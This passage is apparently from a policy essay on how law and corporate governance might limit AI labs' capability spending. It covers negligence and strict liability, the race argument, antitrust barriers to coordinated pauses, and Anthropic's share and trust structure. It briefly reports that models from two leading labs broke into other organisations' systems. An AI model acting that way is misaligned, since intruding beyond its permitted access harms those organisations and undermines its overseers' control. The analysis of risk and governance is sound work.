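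Schwarcz replies that specific rules have not been enough to control the risks banks take, and that managers know far more than outsiders about their own projects. He found a partial precedent in Iceland, where the law appears to require some financial firms to operate in the interests of both shareholders and the entire economy. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's rules require large banks' risk committees to consider risks to the bank. A committee member who put the public first might breach her duty to the bank's investors. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee don't face that conflict, because they are not allowed to consider investors' interests on safety issues.

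### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence law already requires a company to pay for harm it causes strangers by failing to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand gave a short formula for deciding how much care is reasonable.

The case was about a barge full of flour in New York harbour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours when a tug's crew adjusted the ropes and the barge drifted off. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge below the waterline, and the barge sank. An attendant on board could have called for help in time. Under Hand's test, the owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and keeping an attendant aboard during working hours cost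 little, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

When a precaution reduces a danger without removing it, the Hand formula compares the precaution's cost with the expected harm it averts. The hypothetical company's safeguards cost $2 billion and avert $5 billion of expected harm, so a company that trained the model without them would be negligent under the formula.

But this depends on the probability. Below 1 in 2,500, the safeguards cost more than the expected harm they avert. Hand could rely on the common experience of a busy harbour, where barges broke loose fairly often. A jury that considered the training run after a disaster would have no such experience, and hindsight would probably make it doubt that 1 in 10,000 had been an honest estimate. This would make a finding of negligence more likely, but it wouldn't help a board decide beforehand what the law requires.

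The threat of damages is also too weak to change the company's decision. If the disaster happened, victims could collect at most $500 billion in total, because the company would then have nothing left. Without the safeguards, the company's expected damages are therefore only $0.5 billion. Negligence law requires the company to buy the safeguards, and it would owe no damages if it did, but they cost $2 billion, so the company is richer on average without them.

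A conscientious board would take the precaution anyway. Directors of Delaware corporations may not choose to break the law for profit, though it is less settled whether that rule covers a deliberate decision to be careless towards strangers. If it did, a board that accepted its staff's figures and still skipped the safeguards would face serious legal risk.

### Careful training, and too much of it

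Suppose the company buys the safeguards and trains the model. It has met the standard of care, so it owes nothing if the disaster happens. But even with the safeguards, training would cause $5 billion of expected harm and earn $2 billion of profit. On those figures alone, the company should not go ahead. If users would also gain more than $3 billion beyond what they pay, training the model would be worth the risk.

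Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, explained in 1980 why negligence law doesn't stop people from doing risky things too often. A driver who obeys every rule of the road still has a small chance of hitting somebody on each trip. Negligence law makes her drive carefully, but she doesn't pay for the accidents that happen despite her care, so she has no reason to consider them when deciding how often to drive.

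In principle, a court could treat staying home, or not training a model, as one more precaution. Forgoing the careful run costs $2 billion in profit and averts $5 billion in harm, so the Hand formula appears to require it. Judges rarely use the formula this way because they would have to value everything the activity is good for. The cost of a safeguard is reasonably easy to find out, but it is much harder to estimate what a new AI model would have been worth to millions of users. A court that tried would also be setting the company's investment policy.

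Shavell's alternative was strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A strictly liable company counts the harm that care doesn't prevent as a cost, so it does less of the activity. If the hypothetical company had unlimited funds, it would expect to owe $5 billion in damages for a careful training run that earned $2 billion, so it would not train.

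Strict liability adds very little in this case, though, because the company's funds are limited. Its expected bill is still only $0.25 billion with safeguards and $0.5 billion without. The problem is smaller for a company worth more. At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, shareholders would bear up to 15% of a $10 trillion loss.

In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed getting around this by having courts award extra damages after small accidents that revealed a danger of much larger ones. Suppose the hypothetical run without safeguards also had a 1 in 20 chance of an accident that did $10 million of damage, and the safeguards halved that chance too. The company could pay the first $500 billion of a catastrophe, which leaves $9.5 trillion unpaid and an expected unpaid loss of $9.5 billion. Extra damages of $190 billion after each small accident, which the company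 could afford, would cost it $9.5 billion on average, equal to the expected unpaid loss. The company would then expect to lose $6 billion on the run without safeguards and $3 billion with them, so it would choose not to train.

This is an ingenious answer to the problem of losses that nobody can pay, and the attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of warning Weil had in mind. But the court would have to estimate both probabilities. The US Constitution is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages will rarely be acceptable at ten or more times the actual compensation. Punitive damages of $190 billion would be 19,000 times the $10 million in compensation.

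Legislators and courts in 2025 and 2026 have mostly applied liability to harms that companies could afford to pay for. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from that September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. Another Senate bill, the RISE Act, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they published enough information about their models. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless.

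A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 came closer to Shavell's solution. It would have made developers liable to people who weren't using the model, in cases where a person who behaved as the model did would have been at fault. Developers would have been liable even if they had been careful. The bill would have covered the bystanders in the invented case, but they could still have collected only what the company had.

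California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI asks a court to stop conduct as well as impose penalties. An order to stop conduct could work before a catastrophe, and it would depend less on the company's ability to pay. But California's claims rest on an attack that had already happened, and a plaintiff who could point only to an estimated 1 in 1,000 risk would have a much harder case.

### British safety law and gross disproportion

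British safety law requires more care than the Hand formula does. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The law required the Coal Board, which owned the mine, to keep its roadways secure unless that wasn't "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that it couldn't be expected to prop up every one.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident. The owner may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden slightly outweighs the risk.

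Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which protects the public as well as employees. An employer must, as far as is reasonably practicable, run its business without exposing outsiders to health or safety risks. Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, and inspectors can order a dangerous activity to stop. This avoids the main weakness of negligence law, because the state can act before a disaster instead of trying to collect from a bankrupt company afterwards.

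The Act doesn't say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, cites factors from 2 to 10, which came up at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Regulators expect a higher factor where the danger is greater.

The invented company's safeguards avert more in expected losses than they cost, so British law would clearly require them. But one director puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, and by her estimate the safeguards cost $2 billion and avert only $0.5 billion in expected losses. She could refuse them under the Hand formula. Under the stricter British test, she would have to argue that a ratio of four to one is grossly disproportionate, which would be difficult when the possible loss is $10 trillion.

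Gross disproportion is still mainly a test of care, because it is normally used to decide how to make an activity safer, on the assumption that the activity will go ahead. But the regulator's guidance adds a limit on risk that applies however much an activity earns. In 2001 the regulator suggested treating an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the invented disaster would kill at least 50 people, one such run a year would exceed the limit even with the safeguards, which only reduce the chance to 1 in 2,000. The limit is guidance for sites such as chemical plants, not a rule of law, but it shows that a safety regulator can set a maximum risk without valuing the benefits of the activity.

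Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the 1974 Act already applies to how it conducts its business there. No prosecutor appears to have used the Act against an AI developer over a model's catastrophic risk, and a court might not accept such a case. The Act was written for employers with hazards that inspectors can examine, such as loose rock or a leaking tank.

### How much turns on the probability

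The rules differ in how likely disaster without safeguards would have to be before they changed what the invented company may do or what its shareholders want. The table lists the threshold for each rule and, as before, leaves out users' gains.

| Rule | Chance of disaster | What changes above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders' own interests | 1 in 125 | They prefer not to train |
| Hand formula | 1 in 2,500 | The company must buy the safeguards if it trains |
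| Schwarcz's test with no margin of safety | About 1 in 2,600 | The company may not train |
| Schwarcz's test if investors' gain must be twice the public cost | About 1 in 5,100 | The company may not train |
| British guidance on accidents that kill 50 or more, at one run a year | 1 in 5,000 | The company may not train without the safeguards, or at all above 1 in 2,500 |
| Gross disproportion with a factor of 2 | 1 in 5,000 | The company must buy the safeguards if it trains |
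| Gross disproportion with a factor of 10 | 1 in 25,000 | The company must buy the safeguards if it trains |

If the board uses the staff's estimate of 1 in 1,000, every legal rule in the table would change its decision, though the shareholders would still want to train without safeguards. If it uses the dissenting director's estimate of 1 in 10,000, only the gross disproportion rule would change its decision, and only with a factor of at least four.

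Nobody could show which estimate of the chance of disaster was right, so the side with the burden of proof would tend to lose in court. In a negligence case, that is the injured person, who must show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. In a British safety prosecution, it is the employer, who must show that it could not reasonably have done more.

The British approach would also give a developer a reason to investigate its own risks, because ignorance would be no defence. If a regulator applied a factor of 10, the invented company could skip its $2 billion safeguards only by showing that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 25,000. Existing tests of AI models probably could not support a figure that small.

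## The argument that rivals would build it anyway

Companies that call AI dangerous but keep training stronger models usually argue that competitors would build very powerful AI without them, so the world is better off with a careful company among the leaders. Staying among the leaders means spending about as much as rivals do. A board with a duty to make AI go well may therefore approve that spending, and perhaps has to.

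Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He says Anthropic's answer was to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". The OpenAI Charter claims that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, which connects the argument to spending. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the business also depends on keeping up with rivals, and as playing down how much the company would give up for safety. When a budget serves both the mission and the business, one can't tell from the budget which of them persuaded the board.

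### Would someone else build it?

"Someone will build it anyway" can mean that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, or that somebody will build something just as dangerous at about the same time. The first claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't justify much, because a delay could be very valuable. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

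Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

Rivals also plan partly in response to each other. The invented company's board and its rival's board each take the other's training run as given. Each can honestly say that the other would train anyway, even if neither would train once the other had stopped.

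The argument also depends on the number of serious competitors. Alberto, a blogger, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, one of them could give the other a comfortable lead by stopping. The remaining company could use that lead to be careful, though nobody could make it do so.

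### Would a careful lab at the front help?

A careful lab improves the outcome only if its models are safer than the ones they replace. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every leading lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue. They can't all be right, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have had models break into other organisations' systems.

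A lab needs access to very capable models to study how they go wrong, but it doesn't have to build all of them. Evaluators such as METR have begun working inside the labs. Felstead (2026) reports in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. They tested only publicly available models, which he suggests may be because they feared competition regulators.

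A lab that fell years behind would probably lose customers, researchers and influence over legislation, but a six-month lag might reduce its influence on safety only a little. The case for staying near the frontier is therefore stronger than the case for matching every increase in a rival's budget.

Even if all these claims were true, they would mostly show that a board may spend the money, which company law already allows. To show that the mission requires the spending, the board would need reason to think that taking part leaves people safer than staying out.

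### How much a lab has to displace

In the invented case, the company's run with safeguards carries $5 billion of expected harm. Its rival would train without them, at $10 billion. Suppose the company's run displaces the rival's with probability d, meaning that the rival gives up its own run as a result. Expected harm, in billions of dollars, is then 5 + 10(1 − d) if the company takes part and 10 if it abstains:

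| Chance of displacing the rival's run | Expected harm if the company trains | Expected harm if it abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $12.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 75% | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 100% | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Taking part reduces harm only if d, the chance of displacing the rival's run, is above one half. More generally, d has to exceed the careful run's expected harm divided by the rival's. If the safeguards removed 90% of the danger instead of half, the company's run would carry $1 billion of expected harm, and a 10% chance of displacement would be enough to break even. A company whose models are as dangerous as its rival's can't reduce harm this way.

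A displacement rate above one half looks implausible for today's labs. When one releases a stronger model, the others generally release their own, and no leading lab appears to have publicly cancelled a training run because a more careful competitor got there first. A company could displace part of a run, for example by winning customers whose money would have bought the rival more chips, but it would still have to cut the rival's expected harm by more than half.

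The formula leaves out several effects, some of which make taking part look worse. For example, if the company's run made its rival hurry, the rival's chance of disaster might rise by half, taking its expected harm to $15 billion. The company would then need a better than two-thirds chance of displacing the rival.

Abstaining could also help the rival, which might hire the company's engineers and rent its chips. If that raised the rival's expected harm from $10 billion to $12 billion, the company would need only a 30% displacement probability to justify taking part.

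A leading lab might also influence the rules for everyone. Suppose the company's position let it persuade legislators to require the rival to use its safeguards too. Each run would then carry $5 billion of expected harm, for a total of $10 billion, the same as if the company had abstained and the rival had trained without safeguards. With three such rivals, total expected harm would be $20 billion if the company took part and the rule was in force, compared with $30 billion if the company abstained and there was no rule.

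This is probably the best version of the argument for taking part, because one lab can improve the conduct of many without stopping any of them. But it works only if the lab uses its influence to get strict rules for everyone, and if legislators would be less likely to pass such rules if the lab stayed out.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to study how competition changes the care that AI developers take. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

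The teams differ from a single cautious planner because they want to win. The paper calls the strength of this desire enmity, or e. At e = 0, a team is just as happy if a rival builds safe AI as if it does so itself. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety in equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. That level is m ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and m is the range of possible capabilities. Adding a team lowers safety because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by cutting corners.

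If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity e, again up to 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

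The average chance of disaster, with m and e both set to 1, is:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages follow from the chosen values of m and e, so they are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. More competitors make the race more dangerous in both columns. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's positions, which the three researchers found surprising. Teams in a close race are most tempted to cut corners when they know it is close.

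These results count against joining a race to make it safer, because joining adds a team. But in the model, every team has the same enmity, while the case for a careful lab is that it cares less about winning than the others do. A lab that sincerely meant OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would have low enmity. It would take more care, but that care would slow it down and would protect nobody if a less careful team won.

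The finding about knowledge suggests that the evaluators now entering the labs could make an uncoordinated race worse, because their reports could show each company how close its rivals are. However, the teams in the model can't make agreements. Companies that wanted to slow down together would need to know what the others were doing, so the same information could also make an agreement possible.

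### The counterfactual in fiduciary law

A director with a duty to a mission may consider what will happen if her company doesn't build a model, because that affects whether people end up safer. At OpenAI, where directors must ignore profit on safety decisions, the claim that rivals would build it anyway may be the only good argument for a training run that would do more harm than good by itself. A Delaware judge would probably accept the board's estimate of d if the directors were informed and honestly believed it.

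Courts are much less willing to accept "it would have happened anyway" as an excuse for a fiduciary's breach of loyalty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), an English trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hold the new lease for the child and hand over the profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. The judge worried that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal.

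English courts have kept this strict rule. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that fiduciaries must give up profits from a breach even if they could have earned the same money without one. These cases are about personal gain, so they wouldn't by themselves make a board liable for approving a training run for its company. But the worry in *Keech* applies to AI labs too. The people who say a rival would have trained the model anyway have a financial interest in believing it, and they usually know more about the decision than anyone who might challenge them.

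The excuse is also weak in accident law. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned a landowner's property. The court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial cause of the damage, even though the other fire might have burned the property anyway. A developer whose model caused a disaster would have a weaker excuse than the railway, because its rival would not actually have caused one.

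Checking a board's estimate of d would require evidence about the rival's budget, its models and how it responds to competition, most of which the rival keeps secret. An evaluator with access to both companies could see more, but would normally owe confidentiality to each. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also disputes the evaluators' independence, saying that METR has financial and personal ties to people at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

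A board could still make its claim easier to test. Before approving a training run, it could record which rival run it expected to displace, by when, and how dangerous it expected that rival run to be. A year later, its safety committee could compare the prediction with what the rival did. If the board had predicted displacement five times and the rival had gone ahead with its run each time, the directors would have little basis for predicting it again.

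### The case for slowing down together

If rivals race because they expect each other to race, an agreement is the obvious remedy. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 signatories at launch included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

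The signatories wanted mechanisms for slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow things down alone. The day after the letter's launch, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

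Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a unilateral pause would change who was in front without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. According to Felstead, Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause are that several well-funded labs in more than one country stop on the same terms, check on each other, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

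Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each company would admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Companies could limit how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs or how they use AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A shared limit on training compute would restrict capability investment directly, though Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

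Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But endorsing a slower pace commits a lab to little while the main limits depend on everyone else. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

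In the invented case, the company can reduce the danger by slowing alone. If it has no chance of displacing its rival, abstaining cuts total expected harm by a third, from $15 billion to $10 billion, and costs its shareholders about $2 billion in expected profit. An agreement that both companies would use the safeguards would achieve the same reduction, since each run would then carry $5 billion in expected harm. An agreement that neither would train would reduce the harm to zero.

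In practice the company might also lose its place at the frontier, and with it the influence that could make later runs safer. This is a serious drawback of a long pause but a weaker reason against short ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 without an agreement. Felstead notes that the 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures and that no lab paused. The letter is sometimes cited as proof that no lab will stop unless the others do. Amodei instead suggests that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them during a pause.

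### Why competition law may forbid an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are normally illegal per se, so courts condemn them without hearing the companies' justification.

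A joint pause looks much like an agreement to restrict output. If the invented company and its rival each agreed to cap training spending at $10 billion a year, their customers would probably get weaker models than under competition. The companies' lawyers would want to argue that a safety agreement is different from an ordinary cartel, but they might not get the chance to make that argument.

Courts may not accept safety as a justification, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since much of the danger falls on people who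 never dealt with them, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a lab whose model failed a safety test would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would then pause similar work. Felstead considers the scheme fairly safe legally if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, fall in between.

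The terms that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has a similar problem, because OpenAI could lawfully stop competing by its own choice but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement.

None of this prevents a single company from spending less on capabilities. A lab can cite competition law to explain why it hasn't signed a pact with its rivals, but not why it hasn't limited its own spending.

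Public statements can still create some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a competition case against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to signal that it would stop undercutting its main competitor if the competitor did the same. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same has a similar form, although an essay about preventing a catastrophe has a very different purpose.

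On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying users of AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

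The plaintiffs will probably have the most difficulty proving an agreement, because four chief executives can praise the same idea without promising each other anything. By mid-November the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural ruling did not decide whether a slowdown agreement existed or would be illegal.

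### Proposed exemptions

Existing antitrust protections don't fit a pause well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security warns that an answer often takes months, which is too slow when a danger is urgent.

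The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they said they planned to write new ones, according to Perlman (2026) in *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*. Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, called replacing the old guidelines "key to promoting certainty", the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reported. Labs could use new guidelines to judge when the agencies were likely to object, but the guidelines wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

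Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an exemption that would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. Under their July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific security risk and the scope of the restriction. The risks covered include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement.

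The companies wouldn't need the department's approval, but if somebody sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial part of the agreement to serve any other purpose. Proving that purpose could be hard when a slowdown also saves both companies money or protects their market share. A general cap on capability spending would be harder still to defend, because the companies would have to connect it to a specific risk. An agreement to postpone the two runs in the invented case until both companies had the safeguards would meet the bill's requirements much more easily.

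The government could still ask a court to stop such an agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. It might turn to the argument about rivals and claim, for example, that a pause by American labs would let a less careful Chinese developer take the lead. A judge would have to consider evidence about what the competitor would do, not just the companies' own estimate. But the test would apply only to agreements to slow down, so a lab that kept training would not have to prove in court that its run had displaced a more dangerous one.

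Officials in the Trump administration have been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. According to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and permission to cooperate, though he called this his personal opinion. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out.

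Some in the industry share this suspicion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. He is probably right about sharing test results, but his point doesn't extend to an agreement to train less.

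The objection that rules favor incumbents is strongest against rules with fixed costs, such as a large team of evaluators, which are harder for small companies to afford. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up.

Congress could avoid most of the competition problem by imposing such a limit itself. Felstead points out that companies would not be conspiring if they obeyed a law requiring them to stop at a given level of danger. Amodei also thinks regulating all frontier companies is the most effective way to slow down, since it would cover those that refuse to cooperate.

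## Who controls the board

Congress has not limited how much safety-oriented AI labs can spend on capabilities, so each lab's board still decides. Because directors' duties leave them so much discretion, the amount may depend mostly on who can appoint and remove them.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Ordinary investors can't choose most of Anthropic's board, however many shares they buy. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of shares:

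| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes the majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
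| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust fills four of the seven board seats. The other stockholders elect the remaining three directors, but the founders' 50.1% decides those elections too, so public investors can't fill a seat without the founders' support.

The founders hold their Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each of the seven has one vote. Any four of them can direct the LLC, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone.

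The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists personal holdings that total about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options. That is roughly 9% of the company, worth about $20 billion for each founder at the offering price of $83. If abandoning a training run cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so each would personally lose closer to $400 million.

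The founders' special share can also end. If Libnanews' *Anthropic* has the terms right, this happens once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row and another 450 days have passed. The trust would keep its four seats, and ordinary stockholders would elect the rest. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile investor's takeover.

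### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the trustees. Anthropic kept the size of that majority secret. The power now seems to lie with the founders and employees, who together can overrule the trust on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry a vote on very few matters.

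Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree. Both accounts could be right. The founders might need the support of a large majority of employees, and the trust's independence depends heavily on how large that majority must be.

Outside investors might want to end the trust because it cost them money. Giving the power to overrule the trustees to the founders and employees instead protects the company from those investors, but it weakens the check on the company's own managers, because the trustees are supposed to check the founders' and employees' work.

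Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the share went to someone not committed to the mission. But those provisions only require directors to balance competing interests, and they could do so in a way that favours a larger training budget.

The structure is good at stopping investors from forcing Anthropic to spend more, but it is much less suited to limiting how much the founders choose to spend.

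### What the trustees could do about a training run

Suppose the invented company has Anthropic's structure, and its board approves the $4 billion run without the safeguards. The trustees think this is reckless.

The trustees cannot veto the training run or its budget. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But they can remove the four directors they appointed and elect four others, who could then cancel the run or replace the chief executive.

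The trustees could do that in time only if they knew about the run. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions, such as a merger, but a training run isn't obviously one of them. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who studied OpenAI's founding promises, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. New directors could insist on deciding such questions themselves, but only after someone had raised them.

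Four of the board's seven votes are enough for an ordinary majority, provided all four of the trust's appointees agree with the trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 those appointees included Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. If she had sided with her brother and the two other directors the trust had not appointed, the trust's remaining appointees would have lost four to three. The trustees could have replaced her, but that would have started a public fight with the founders.

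Replacing half the board over one training run would be a drastic step at a company worth $1.5 trillion. The trustees probably have more influence when they first choose a director, because they can ask each candidate how she would judge a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and whether she has ever refused a chief executive anything important.

The trustees' backgrounds also matter. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not "an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic. Frazier called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

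The trust's purposes don't settle how the trustees should use their power. Those purposes match the company's own three-way balance, and Fried and Reiter point out that trustees are therefore never required to ignore investors and could always put them first. A trustee who approved of rapid growth in capabilities would not be betraying the trust.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls the board majority, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the requirement that the committee that nominates directors be fully independent. Daniela Amodei sits on that nominating committee.

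### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's old board had more legal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. It controlled the nonprofit, which controlled the business, and investors had no vote on the board's members. OpenAI had warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

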